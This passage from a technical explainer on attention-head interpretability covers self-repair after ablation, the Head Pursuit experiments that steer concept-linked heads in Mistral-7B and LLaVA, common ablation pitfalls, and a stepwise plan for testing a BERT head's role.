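Removing A lowers the difference by only 0.6, although A contributed 2.0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's own direct contribution:

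$$-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$$

The small drop shows that the model can work nearly as well without A, but A may still contribute a lot in a normal run. Freezing B shows how much A usually contributes.

Self-repair probably also explains why freezing the other heads' attention patterns more than halved the number of heads that had to be steered in the "Aunt Sally" experiment by Kamath and colleagues. Freezing the patterns blocks only repair that relies on heads changing where they attend. Heads can still copy different content, and feed-forward layers can still respond to the steering.

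Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda also found that the "backup" heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even when no heads have been removed, so "backup" describes their role in one task rather than a special kind of head.

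Some self-repair is a side effect of layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling makes everything left in it larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling grows by 2%. These numbers are invented too:

$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$$

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head reacts. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call this a rough guide.

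Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. Removing a head in a model that does this may also remove part of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair.

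Self-repair varies a lot from token to token and sometimes overcompensates, so a fixed correction, such as doubling every measured effect, wouldn't work. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to identify the important heads, since a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, although borderline heads are easier to misjudge.

### Editing one per cent of the heads

Removing a head tests whether a model depends on it. Strengthening or reversing its output can test whether the head controls a particular kind of content. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used this approach on heads that promote words for countries, colours and other concepts.

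The method starts with a list of words for a concept and, for each word, the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output it. It then measures what share of the variation in each head's outputs a combination of these directions can reproduce. The heads with the highest shares are the candidates. Multiplying their outputs by −1 should suppress the concept, and multiplying them by 5 should strengthen it.

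In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly. Basile and colleagues chose the heads using different questions from those in the test. For each test, they also reversed ten random sets of other heads, with the same number of heads from each layer, and saw no significant effect.

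They also compared their selection method with a simpler one, which picks the heads whose outputs give country words the highest average logits. Reversing those heads hurt performance on country questions and other questions equally. This comparison is more demanding than one with random heads because it shows that a head can matter for answering questions without being specific to countries.

A second experiment targeted heads linked to offensive words. The table shows the number of toxic responses relative to the unedited model's, so lower is better.

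| Prompts and number of heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Simpler method | Random heads (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web prompts, 8 heads | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Web prompts, 32 heads | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Engineered prompts, 8 heads | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Engineered prompts, 32 heads | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Given the random controls, it is unlikely that just any change of this size would have reduced toxicity. The advantage over the simpler method is less consistent, and the largest reductions required changing about 3% of the heads rather than 1%.

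In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which describes images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept more than 80% of their original quality score. Strengthening 32 heads increased the number of colour words by more than 60%, with similar results for words about sentiment and quantity.

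These experiments show that the heads can control the concepts, but the experiments overstate how much the model normally relies on those heads. If a head adds 2 to the score of "pink", removing the head lowers the score by 2, while reversing its contribution lowers the score by 4 because it now subtracts 2. A mean or resampling ablation of the same heads would show how much the unedited model depends on them.

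### Mistakes that produce a convincing result

Ablation can put a model into a state that no real text would produce, and the model's failures in that state may be poor evidence of what the head does. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation triggered the rescaling effect on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. They suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. Multiplying a head's output by −1 or 5 can also put the model into an unrealistic state, so it's worth checking that the model still handles unrelated text normally.

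A single prompt template can make a head that tracks position look like one that tracks meaning. If "Mary" is always the second word, tests can't distinguish a head that attends to the second word from one that attends to the correct name. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, but these didn't cover every case. When they repeated both names, the heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which their account didn't explain.

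Without a random-head control, a large effect may only show that the model is fragile. If reversing eight chosen heads lowers a score by 30%, and reversing eight random heads from the same layers lowers it by 25%, the choice of heads explains little of the drop. Using more random sets makes a chance result less likely. With ten random sets, a chosen set with no special role would still have a larger effect than all of them about one time in eleven. With 99, this would happen one time in a hundred.

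### From a viewed pattern to a held-out test

When Hoover and colleagues masked "escape", head 3 of layer 5 in BERT attended to the "to" just before it. The guess is that this attention helps BERT to predict a verb. A researcher could test it in this order:

1. Write down the prediction. Blocking the head's attention to "to" should lower the average logit of a fixed list of verbs compared with a fixed list of nouns.
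2. Build matched pairs, such as "She wanted to" and "She wanted the", each followed by a masked word. Patch all 144 heads one at a time in both directions, and see whether this head stands out.
3. Patch the head's attention pattern and its values separately. If only the values matter, the line in the viewer is real but doesn't explain the difference between the prompts.
4. Repeat the test with the other heads' patterns frozen. If the effect grows, other heads were compensating.
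5. Make the same change to the other 11 heads in the layer, and to random heads elsewhere.
6. Fix the head, the measure and the size of effect that would count as success. Then run the test once on new sentences from several kinds of text. Include cases where "to" comes before a noun, as in "She walked to school".

The last cases can separate two explanations that make the same predictions for every earlier sentence. If blocking the head also lowers the verbs' scores before "school", the head probably responds to the word "to" itself, and later layers must determine whether a verb follows.
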